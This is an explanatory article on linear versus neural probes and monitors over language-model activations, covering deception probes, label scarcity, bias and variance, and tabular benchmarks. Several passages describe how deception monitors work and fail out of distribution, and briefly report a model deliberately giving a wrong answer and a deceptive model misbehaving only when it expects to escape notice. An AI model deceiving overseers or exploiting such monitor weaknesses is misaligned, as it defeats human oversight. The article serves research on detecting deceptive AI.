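# Linear or neural readouts for AI safety probes, monitors and representation maps

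## Readouts of a model's activations and why labels are scarce

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The model's design fixes the length of this list, d. In Meta's Llama 3 family, d is 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, and 16,384 for the largest model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A conversation of 56 tokens therefore produces 1,792 activations in the smaller model, or about seven million numbers, which nobody can interpret just by reading them.

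A readout is a small function that turns a model's activations into a score, a label or another vector. To train one, the builder runs the model over a set of texts, stores the activations, labels each text and fits the readout to predict the labels from the activations. Training changes only the readout's parameters.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear form of this method and applied it to image classifiers. At each layer they trained a separate classifier, which they called a probe, without letting its training change the network. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activation and W and b are the probe's own weights. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the top, with almost no increases between layers. Later layers make the answer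 easier for a linear classifier to extract, but they cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, since each layer works only from what it receives. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training set, which makes its measurements meaningless.

For some years probing was mostly a tool of linguistics. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer. Safety researchers have since put readouts to three uses:

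- A **probe** detects or measures one concept, such as deception. Researchers use it to find out whether, and at which layer, activations carry information about that concept.
- A **monitor** is a probe or other classifier that runs on live traffic and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse. The attraction is cost. The model has already computed the activations in order to answer, and McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a second language model reading the same text.
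- A **representation map** outputs a vector. It may translate one model's activations into another's, which is necessary because two separately trained networks can give their neurons quite different roles. Or it may translate them into the variables of a hypothesis, such as the contents of each square on the board for a model trained on records of the game Othello.

### From a transcript to a score

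Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a probe for deceptive answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, following a design from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They started from 306 true statements and put each into two transcripts. The system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) describes the assistant as honest in one transcript and deceptive in the other. In both, a user asks for a fact, and the assistant gives the same reply, which is the true statement without its last five words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply could still end truthfully or falsely. This yields 612 transcripts, half labelled "honest" and half "deceptive".

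Bajwa and Poesio then ran the model and kept the layer 12 activations for only the tokens of the cut-off reply, which are 7 of the 56 tokens in the Pluto example. They left out the system prompt's tokens because those contain the words "honest" and "deceptive", and a probe could score perfectly by detecting those words. The model's attention mechanism mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the reply tokens' activations still carry some information about the prompt, and any difference between the two sets of activations has to come from that information.

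A linear readout gives each activation x the score

w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each of the d entries and b is a constant. Bajwa and Poesio found w in two ways. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the two labels, under a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which keeps a fit simple. The difference-of-means probe needs no search: w is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. To score a new transcript, one version of the probe averages the scores of the reply's tokens.

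With d = 4,096 the linear probe has 4,097 trained numbers. A neural readout adds at least one nonlinear layer. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and with one hidden layer it computes

v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. If the hidden layer is 256 wide, W has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 entries, c and v have 256 each, and b is one more. The total is 1,049,089, about 256 times the linear count. Bajwa and Poesio held back a fifth of their facts for testing, which left roughly 490 transcripts to train on, fewer than the parameters of even the linear probe. Whether that is fatal depends on the balance of bias and variance, and regularisation shifts it. A builder can also shrink the input. The lie detector in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) averages the activations over the reply and projects the result down to 256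 numbers, so that a linear probe on that vector alone would need only 257.

The extra million parameters let an MLP probe detect some properties that a linear probe can't. Suppose a user makes a claim and the reply agrees or disagrees with it. Let p be +1 if the reply agrees and −1 if it does not, and let q be +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The reply is truthful when p and q match. No weighted sum of p and q separates the two matching cases from the two mismatched ones, but two ReLU units do, because ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) equals 2 when p and q match and 0 when they don't. If an activation stored only p and q, a tiny MLP could therefore detect truthful replies but a linear probe could not. A linear probe is enough if the model has already computed whether the reply is truthful and stores the result along a separate direction.

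The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits this wording to Elhage and colleagues. The strong version covers every feature that a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that a model stores a feature linearly and that a linear readout can recover it. A builder who picks a linear probe assumes that the second claim holds for one concept at one layer.

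### What "expressive" can mean

Researchers call one readout more expressive than another for three largely unrelated reasons. The readouts may differ in the function applied to each activation, which can be linear or an MLP. They may differ in the pooling rule, which combines many per-token results into one score for a text and can be a plain average, a maximum or something learned. They may also differ in span, the set of tokens and layers the readout receives, which can range from a single activation to a whole conversation at several layers.

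| Readout | Function on each activation | Pooling | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | linear | mean of token scores | reply tokens, layer 12 of 32 |
| McKenzie and colleagues, high-stakes situations | linear | learned attention weights | whole conversation, layer 31 of 80 |
| Kramár and colleagues, MLP baseline for cyber misuse | MLP | mean of token scores | whole prompt, one middle layer |
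| Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* | one nonlinear layer | recurrent network | all tokens so far, a chosen set of layers |

The choices of function and pooling interact. With a linear function, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, but with an MLP the results differ. An attention probe weights each token by a learned function of its activation, so the score for the whole text is not linear in the activations, even if the score for each token is. The same probe can therefore be called linear in one paper and nonlinear in another, and a neural readout may beat a linear baseline because of its pooling or extra layers. A fair comparison of linear and neural functions uses the same pooling and span for both.

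### Measuring a readout

A monitor needs a threshold, and two rates measure its performance at any given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

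A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false positive rate is kept low. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes that look for high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm. Their best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on test data, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best of them caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier in the comparison caught 55%, so the task is hard for both methods, and neither rate is high enough for a monitor meant to work alone.

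Test data matter at least as much as the metric. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set, while out-of-distribution data differ, slightly or greatly, in source, style or situation. On held-out facts from their own set, three of the five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained reached an AUROC of 1.000. On a set of role-playing scenarios, where a character has a reason to lie, the best of the five reached 0.706. On another out-of-distribution set, four of the five scored above 0.95. In that set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the context differs.

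### Why labels are scarce

The Pluto transcripts are easy to produce because they contain no actual deception. A model received an instruction to be deceptive, followed by an unfinished true sentence that someone else wrote. Developers would much rather train on real cases of deception, but they have few.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) offers two explanations for why examples of misbehavior are rare. Training may have succeeded in making models behave, or a deceptive model may misbehave only occasionally, when it expects to get away with it. Either way, the developer has thousands of harmless transcripts and a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim imitated this with 1 to 10 spam emails against 1,750 legitimate ones, and with a similar imbalance on an honesty benchmark. Training on all the negatives beat training on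 equal numbers of positives and negatives by about 0.05 AUROC on average for the five best probes. The extra harmless examples are therefore worth keeping, though spam is an easy concept for a modern model and strategic deception may not be.

Large datasets do not solve the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehood. Because models rarely deceive spontaneously, it constructed 76% of the transcripts from existing datasets. For almost all the models it probed, every transcript came from a source other than the model itself.

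Even when a suspicious transcript turns up, someone has to decide whether it shows deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that the label "deceptive" is a claim about what a model believes and intends. They describe a test in which the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. Judged by the answer key alone, this is a lie, but a model trying to deceive the user would not have admitted it. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what the model believed, in which case its answer was honest.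 The model's written reasoning can settle some cases, but a labeller who relies on it will mislabel as honest any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention.

Simpler concepts have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that people who checked GPT-4o's high-stakes labels agreed with 86.7% of them but agreed with each other only 77.6% of the time.

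Because labelled examples are scarce, probe builders generate their own. Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that training data for monitoring probes are "almost always synthetic", and synthetic text has its own stylistic patterns. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam, doubling the positives helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they had begun to fit the generator's style. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that relied on telltale words from their roughly 8,000 synthetic ones, but the trained probe still flagged a food delivery that came through "the emergency exit". Adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94.

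Deception probes lose more performance when applied to new datasets. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts on ten deception datasets and got a mean AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained on data from the test distribution scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contained enough information to separate the classes, but the probe learned a different distinction from the easily obtained prompt labels.

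The usefulness of a set of labels also depends on how much the examples cover, so two hundred labels may be only as useful as a much smaller varied set if they all show the same failure. Checkervarty measured how many synthetic samples a probe needs to achieve half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations and 164 for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Training a probe on one kind of failure to follow instructions helped little with the other kinds, on which it typically scored 0.59 in real conversations.

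Labels are easier to get for some safety concepts. Alfano and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse monitor on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. An automated attacker can generate misuse in bulk, and a language model can usually classify a request as harmful or harmless from the text alone, with uncertain cases dropped. Their readout includes a recurrent network and has about 350,000 parameters, which a dataset of that size can plausibly support. A few hundred doubtful transcripts of deception probably can't, so a builder who has only those may need a simpler readout.

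## Estimating how complex a readout the labels can support

A readout can fail on new data because it is too simple to capture the distinction, or because it has fitted chance patterns in its training set. A more complex readout can reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so a builder needs to know which is larger with the labels available. Statisticians separate the two with the bias-variance decomposition.

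### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a property has the true value f(x) for an activation x, and each label y equals f(x) plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². A training set S yields a fitted readout f̂_S. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction at x over all the training sets of size n that the builder might have drawn. The expected squared error at x is then

E[(y − f̂_S(x))²] = (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂_S(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ²

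- **Squared bias**, (f(x) − f̄(x))², is the error that remains after averaging out the luck of the draw. A linear readout that receives only whether a reply agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is true would still misjudge truthfulness with ten million labels.
- **Variance**, E[(f̂_S(x) − f̄(x))²], measures how far the prediction moves when the builder draws a different training set. It usually shrinks as n grows.
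- **Noise**, σ², comes from the labels, and no readout can remove it. The people who checked the high-stakes labels of McKenzie and colleagues often disagreed with each other, so part of any probe's measured error on that task belongs here.

With yes-or-no labels and accuracy as the score, the three terms no longer simply add up, but the same three sources of error remain.

A more expressive readout usually has less bias and more variance. Suppose, for illustration, that with n labels a linear readout has an error rate of 0.08 + 4/n and a neural one 0.03 + 29/n. With 100 labels, the linear readout errs 12% of the time and the neural one 32%. With 500, both err 8.8% of the time. With 5,000, the linear readout errs 8.1% of the time and the neural one 3.6%. The better choice therefore depends on how many labels are available, and in this example the neural readout is better only with more than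 500.

### A linear probe can overfit too

It is tempting to conclude that a linear probe is safe with few labels. A small example shows why it may not be.

Suppose the activations of positive examples follow the normal distribution N(μ, I), which has mean μ and independent noise of variance 1 in each of the d entries. Negative examples follow N(−μ, I). The classes are equally common, |μ| = 2, and the builder knows that the midpoint between them is zero, so the probe needs no constant b. The most accurate possible readout, available to someone who knew μ, classifies x by the sign of μ·x. For a positive example, this score has mean |μ|² = 4 and standard deviation |μ| = 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

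The builder doesn't know μ and estimates it from n labelled examples. Writing y = +1 or −1 for the labels, the estimate is

m = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + e

For balanced classes, m is half the difference between the two class averages, so this is a difference-of-means probe. Each entry of the error e has variance 1/n, which looks harmless, but there are d entries and together they give |e|² ≈ d/n. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Hence m·μ ≈ |μ|² and |m|² ≈ |μ|² + d/n. A new positive example's score m·x has mean m·μ and standard deviation |m|, which gives

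accuracy ≈ Φ(|μ|² / √(|μ|² + d/n))

| Dimensions d | Labels n | d/n | Cosine between m and μ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | 40.96 | 0.30 | 72% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.10 | 0.70 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 96% |

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 labels, the error in the learned direction has length 6.4, more than three times the length of the signal. The probe still classifies practically all of its 100 training examples correctly, because each example contributed to m. Its score therefore contains the term x·x/n, about 41, which pushes it to the correct side. Accuracy on new data is only 72%, so the probe overfits even without a hidden layer. The best possible readout here is linear and reaches 97.7%, so the whole shortfall comes from variance rather than from the linear form.

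In the last row, the builder knows which 100 dimensions contain the signal and discards the other 3,996, which removes most of the noise without losing any signal. A readout trained on 100 labels then does better than one trained on 1,000 labels in the full space. Regularisation and the number of dimensions over which the activations actually vary therefore matter at least as much as linearity in keeping a readout simple.

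The direction is easier to estimate from real activations than in this example, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. To check an estimate, the builder can compute m from each of two independent training sets of size n and take the cosine between the results. In the Gaussian example, this cosine is about |μ|² / (|μ|² + d/n), or 1/(1 + c/n) with c = d/|μ|². Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, fitted this curve to difference-of-means directions in real models, using pairs of sentences in which only one expresses a concept. Counted in pairs, c is 512 in the Gaussian example, while Henry's median was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 19c pairs, or about 930 for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. These are extrapolations, and a separate pilot put Gemma's c nearer 81. Still, the medians differ roughly fifteenfold,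 although Gemma's activations have at most three times as many dimensions as GPT-2's. Henry attributes the difference to the contrast between paired sentences spreading over more directions in Gemma-2 (effectively 20 to 78) than in other model families (3 to 14).

Before choosing a readout, a builder can split the labels in half, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between the two. With 250 pairs per concept, Henry got 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.966 to 0.975 for seven other models. A low cosine means that the difference of means needs more pairs or that another estimator should replace it. The cosine can be low even when the information is present. Classifiers trained on half of the Gemma pairs separated the other half with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999.

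### Why parameter count misleads

The MLP described earlier has about 256 times as many parameters as the linear probe, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much more easily the MLP overfits.

One reason is that both linear and neural readouts can memorise a small training set. A linear classifier in d dimensions can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, as long as the points don't all lie on one hyperplane. Bajwa and Poesio's linear probes had far more weights than training transcripts, so they could probably have fitted those transcripts perfectly even with random labels. If either kind of readout generalises from so few examples, the reason must be something other than its parameter count.

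Parameter count can also understate capacity. The classifier sign(sin(ωt)) has only one parameter, but ω can be chosen to fit any labelling of any finite set of the points t = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

More often it overstates capacity, because regularisation restricts what the parameters can do. For ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights to a squared-error fit, statisticians measure the effective number of parameters as

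df(λ) = Σ sⱼ / (sⱼ + λ)

where sⱼ is the variance of the training activations along their j-th principal direction. (Principal directions are perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the data vary along them.) A direction with variance far above λ counts as nearly one parameter, and a direction far below λ as nearly none. Take activations with variance 10 along 100 directions and 0.01 along the remaining 3,996. With λ = 0.001 the probe has about 3,733 effective parameters. With λ = 1 it has about 131, though it still stores 4,096 weights. Weight decay and early stopping restrain an MLP in a similar way, so a well-regularised MLP may vary less from sample to sample than a linear probe with no penalty.

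### Choosing among linear estimators

If the penalty matters this much, then "a linear probe" is not yet a complete choice. Three common recipes place bias and variance differently.

The difference of means has very low variance because it only computes averages, but it is biased because it treats all directions alike. Suppose an activation has two entries, the classes are centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the noise has variance 25 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. The difference of means weights both entries equally, so noise in the first drowns out the signal in the second, and accuracy stays at 65% however many labels the builder collects. Dividing each weight by its entry's noise variance raises accuracy to 98%. When entries are correlated, the correction requires estimating their full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct values for d = 4,096.

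Logistic regression avoids estimating that matrix, but when some weights separate the training set perfectly, scaling them up always brings the loss closer to zero, so no finite weights minimize it. Adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)|w|² ensures a finite solution. When λ is very large, the weights stay near zero, where the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) is almost exactly log 2 − z/2, and with balanced classes the solution is then proportional to the difference of means. As λ falls, the direction adapts more to the training examples nearest the boundary. Tuning λ therefore lets the builder move between a rigid estimator and a flexible one while keeping the readout linear.

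The third recipe, principal component analysis (PCA) followed by regression, keeps the k directions with the most variance and fits a regression on those k numbers. Finding the directions requires no labels, and unlabelled activations are plentiful. This is a practical version of the 100-dimensional row in the table above, except that it selects directions by variance, without knowing where the signal lies. It can therefore discard the signal. In the two-entry example, keeping only the top component retains the noisy entry and drops most of the useful one, giving an accuracy of 58%. Ridge shrinks low-variance directions gradually instead of dropping them, so it can still use a concept stored in one of them if the labels support it strongly enough.

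Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning that it models only the label given the features. Naive Bayes is generative, meaning that it models how each class produces its features, treating each feature separately, and then infers the label. The difference of means is closely related to naive Bayes, since it is the right classifier if both classes are round Gaussian clouds of the same size. Ng and Jordan found that logistic regression has lower error with unlimited data, but that naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error limit with far fewer examples. The generative classifier is therefore often more accurate on small training sets and the discriminative one on large ones. In their analysis, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm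 of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

The logarithmic growth assumes that a fair share of the features carry some evidence, so that the total evidence grows with their number. In the Gaussian example, |μ| stays at 2 whatever d is, so the number of labels required grows in proportion to d even for the difference of means. Xue and Titterington ran their own experiments and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and concluded that the two regimes may not be so reliable. The logarithmic result is a good reason to try a generative estimator when labels are few, but it doesn't give a sample size at which to switch to a discriminative one.

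### What happens on real activations

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off directly in *RAPTOR*. Their method, also called RAPTOR, is ridge logistic regression with a tuned penalty. For each layer, they rescale every entry to unit variance, try 100 values of the penalty λ, keep the one that scores best on validation data, and refit. They compared RAPTOR with a fixed λ of 1/n, the difference of means, and a nonlinear method called xRFM. The comparison covered six language models and six datasets on subjects such as sentiment, sarcasm and factual truth. To measure stability, they dropped a random fifth of the training data 20 times and computed the average cosine between the resulting directions.

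| Readout | Mean accuracy at the best layer | Median cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Ridge, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| xRFM (nonlinear) | 86.4% | 0.70 |

The three linear readouts have the same number of weights, and yet tuning one penalty is worth three to four points of accuracy. The difference of means barely changes between subsamples but is the least accurate, which is what high bias and low variance look like. (The cosines come from three of the six models, and the figure for xRFM uses rescaled coordinates, so it is only roughly comparable.)

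The averages hide that the ranking of the difference of means and the fixed-penalty regression depended on the dataset. On a dataset of common-knowledge claims, where no method exceeded 76%, the difference of means beat the fixed penalty in all six models. On sarcasm, an easier task, the fixed penalty won by three to six points in every model. Both results fit the theory. When labels are hard to predict, a lightly penalised regression overfits to noise, and the difference of means does better because it is a cruder estimator. The tuned penalty beat both methods on both datasets.

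Gao and colleagues also analyzed ridge logistic regression when n is comparable to d, whereas classical statistics assumes that n is far larger. They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio δ = n/d, with Gaussian activations and labels drawn from a logistic rule that has one true direction. The learned direction splits into a part of size α along the true direction and a part of size σ perpendicular to it. For a given signal strength, accuracy depends on the probe only through α/σ. Two probes trained on independent samples have a cosine of about α²/(α² + σ²), which is the formula from the Gaussian example, with α = |μ| and σ² = d/n. Changing λ changes both α and σ, and accuracy can both rise and fall as λ grows, so the builder has to search for a good value.

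This regime is realistic. A linear classifier could separate the training data without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. Gao and colleagues then varied n on real activations and compared the measured accuracy with the theory's predictions. The median rank correlation over 12 settings was 0.86. They chose the best λ for each setting after seeing the results, which inflates the correlation, and it reflects how well the theory predicts the trend with n/d more than the exact accuracy.

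In the comparison in Henry, most of logistic regression's advantage over the difference of means came from cases where the difference of means did poorly. The comparison covers 17 concepts in six models, with 400 training and 100 test examples each. Activations had 2,048 to 2,560 entries, so the probes had at least five times as many weights as training examples. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.998 and the difference of means 0.965, but the median gap was only 0.008. In the 54 of 102 cases where the difference of means already reached 0.99, logistic regression added 0.002. In the 22 cases where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. Those 22 cases were concentrated in four concepts, namely deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. On the last three, logistic regression matched or exceeded its average across concepts, so the information was linearly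 readable but the difference of means did not capture it. That error is bias, which more training pairs would not have reduced.

Deception was the only concept on which both estimators got worse, at 0.880 and 0.976. The labels may be at fault, since human raters judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, because the "non-deceptive" sentences often expressed honesty instead of merely lacking deception. Henry also suspects the labels, but argues that a probe with more parameters than examples should be able to separate the classes. That argument is weak, because a linear probe with 41 times as many dimensions as labels reached only 72% in the Gaussian example, where every label was correct. Whatever the cause, a safety team can't assume that average results on a benchmark will hold for the concept it cares about most.

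### One to ten positive examples

The Gaussian example assumed balanced classes, while a developer looking for misbehaviour may have ten positives and thousands of negatives. For the difference of means, the error in each class average depends on that class's own count. The formula for accuracy still holds if n becomes

4·n₊·n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Ten of each give 20. Ten positives with 1,750 negatives give almost 40, and no number of further negatives can take the figure past 40. In this model, then, unlimited negatives are worth at most a doubling of the balanced dataset.

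How much a doubling helps depends on the effective dimension and the number of positives. With 100 dimensions, the extra negatives raise accuracy from 91% to 94% when there are 10 positives, but only from 97.3% to 97.5% when there are 150. With 4,096 dimensions, the extra negatives would add five percentage points at 150 positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's measurements look like the low-dimensional case. The gain was about 0.05 AUROC with 1 to 10 positives, but with 50 to 150 positives it fell to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on the honesty benchmark. Recall at a 1% false positive rate, which matters more for monitoring, rose by 0.093 on spam with 1 to 10 positives. The advantage mostly disappeared when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of email, with AUROC rising by 0.012 but recall falling by 0.031. Knowing precisely what harmless email looks like apparently helps little in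 recognising harmless text messages.

In the same experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim reweighted the linear probe's training loss so that the few positives counted as much as all the negatives. They also fixed every penalty in advance for their main results, because someone with five positives can't spare any for validation. A readout that needs careful tuning is hard to use with so few positives, however accurate it is when well tuned. Probes on larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to need fewer positives, though not at every step up in size. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so in the terms of the Gaussian example, either the separation between classes must have grown enough to compensate or the effective dimension must have stayed small.

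### Drawing a learning curve

Formulas can't tell a builder the effective dimension of a new concept or the bias of a linear readout for it. A learning curve, which plots test performance against the number of training labels, measures their combined effect. Published designs are easy to copy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses 20 training sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 1,024, with one standard test set. Gao and colleagues used six sizes and five random draws of each. A procedure along these lines would be:

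1. Set the test data aside first, and keep related examples together. If two transcripts share a fact, a scenario or a template, both go on the same side of the split.
2. Shuffle the training data and take nested subsamples, for example the first 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, so that each contains the one before. Differences between sizes then reflect the added labels more than a change of sample.
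3. At every size, train a linear and a neural readout on the same layer and tokens with the same pooling. Tune the regularisation of each by cross-validation inside the subsample, because a penalty chosen with all the labels would give the small samples information they should not have.
4. Repeat with at least five new shuffles, and more at the small sizes, where results vary most. For each shuffle, record the difference between the two readouts as well as their separate scores.
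5. Plot training and test performance against the logarithm of n.

The way the data is split in step 1 can decide the result. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, RAPTOR outperformed the nonlinear xRFM by 1.94 percentage points when Gao and colleagues split the rows at random, but by only 0.01 points when they kept all statements about the same subject together. Grouping also matters for the horizontal axis. If 400 transcripts come from 20 scenarios, the builder should add whole scenarios at a time, since the number of scenarios may be a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of transcripts.

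The training and test curves show which kind of error dominates. If training performance is near perfect and test performance is lower but still rising, the problem is variance, and more labels, a stronger penalty or fewer dimensions should help. If the two curves have converged at poor performance, more labels of the same kind will not help. The readout may be too simple, the labels may be noisy, or the layer may lack the information. If a neural readout does better on the same data, that suggests the original readout was too simple. Henry compared the difference of means with a PCA-based direction at 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 pairs and found a small gap that did not shrink. Variance falls with more data, so a constant gap suggests that the two readouts differ in bias.

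A neural curve that starts below the linear one and crosses it within the available range is good evidence that the labels support the more complex readout. If the neural curve is still below at the largest n but rising faster, the linear readout is the better choice for now, and the slopes roughly indicate how many more labels the neural readout would need to catch up. Small differences may be noise. With 100 test examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about three percentage points, and with 20 positive test examples, recall can change only in steps of five points. Comparing the readouts on the same examples reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

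Five positives are too few to plot a learning curve. The builder can instead run the procedure on a related concept that has plenty of labels, cutting its positives down to five, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with spam. How well the result transfers depends on whether the two concepts are about equally easy to read from the activations. Results on small tabular datasets and direct comparisons of linear and MLP probes also give a first idea of how many labels an MLP usually needs to outperform a linear probe.

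## What benchmarks on small tabular datasets show

Tabular data are arranged like a spreadsheet in which each row is a patient and each column is a measurement such as blood pressure. Labelled activations have the same form, with a text in each row and an activation entry in each column. Researchers have compared simple and complex models far more often on tables than on activations, because public tables are plentiful and most models train on them quickly. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) is one study that trained 538,650 models on 176 tables. If simple models did better whenever a table had few rows, that would be a good argument for using a linear probe with 300 labelled transcripts.

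Benchmarks of tabular data define "small" differently. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, call 10,000 training rows medium-sized and leave out tables with fewer than 3,000 rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, defines tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows as tiny and those with up to 10,000 as small. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on about 490 transcripts, which is tiny by that definition, and results at 10,000 rows may not apply to a dataset that size.

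### Trees against neural networks

For decades, the usual choice for predicting from tabular data was an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by testing one column at a time, such as whether a patient is over 60. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations of gradient boosting.

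Grinsztajn and colleagues tested whether neural networks had caught up with tree ensembles by 2022. They compared three tree ensembles with four networks, including an MLP, on 45 tables, capping the training sets at 10,000 rows and trying about 400 random settings per table. The trees performed better at every tuning budget. One reason is that networks tend to learn smooth functions. When the researchers smoothed the training labels, which removed abrupt changes, the trees lost a good deal of accuracy and the networks hardly any, probably because the networks had not learned the abrupt patterns in the first place.

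Grinsztajn and colleagues also discarded every table on which a default linear model scored within 5% of both a default network and a default boosting model. That makes sense for comparing trees with networks, but it means their benchmark can't show how often a linear model is good enough.

McElfresh and colleagues kept the easy tables and included much smaller ones, down to 32 rows. They ran 19 algorithms with up to 30 settings each and ranked them by accuracy on every table. These are the mean ranks for some of the algorithms, where 1 is best and 19 is worst:

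| Algorithm | 98 tables of all sizes | 57 tables with at most 1,250 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (a pretrained network) | 5.89 | 4.88 |
| CatBoost | 5.50 | 5.37 |
| Random forest | 8.26 | 7.65 |
| LightGBM | 8.46 | 10.00 |
| MLP, better version | 9.85 | 9.77 |
| Logistic regression | 12.18 | 10.21 |
| MLP, weaker version | 12.00 | 11.49 |

Logistic regression ranked 16th of 19 overall and 12th on the small tables, where it was almost level with LightGBM and fell between the two MLPs. The choice between a linear model and a plain MLP most resembles the one a probe builder faces, and it made little difference to the average rank on small tables. Ranks also varied a lot from table to table, and nearly every algorithm, including logistic regression, came first on at least one table and last on at least one other.

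In the paper, networks do better when the columns are regular, while boosted trees handle skewed or heavy-tailed columns better and gain more from additional rows. For about a third of the tables, however, lightly tuning CatBoost improved results more than choosing between the best untuned network and the best untuned boosting model. Tuning mattered in a similar way for Gao and colleagues' ridge probes on activations.

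### Where linear models rank now

Newer benchmarks tune every method more thoroughly, and linear models do worse in them. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 tables by hand from 1,053 and tested 16 models. They tried about 200 settings for most models and combined each model's settings into an ensemble. They scored the models with Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and set an untuned random forest at 1,000. Linear models reached 919, ahead of only nearest neighbours, a method that copies the labels of the most similar rows. An ordinary MLP reached 1,334, and a modern one called RealMLP reached 1,569. At those ratings, RealMLP should beat the linear model about 98% of the time. On average, the best method's error on a table was 31% lower than the linear model's.

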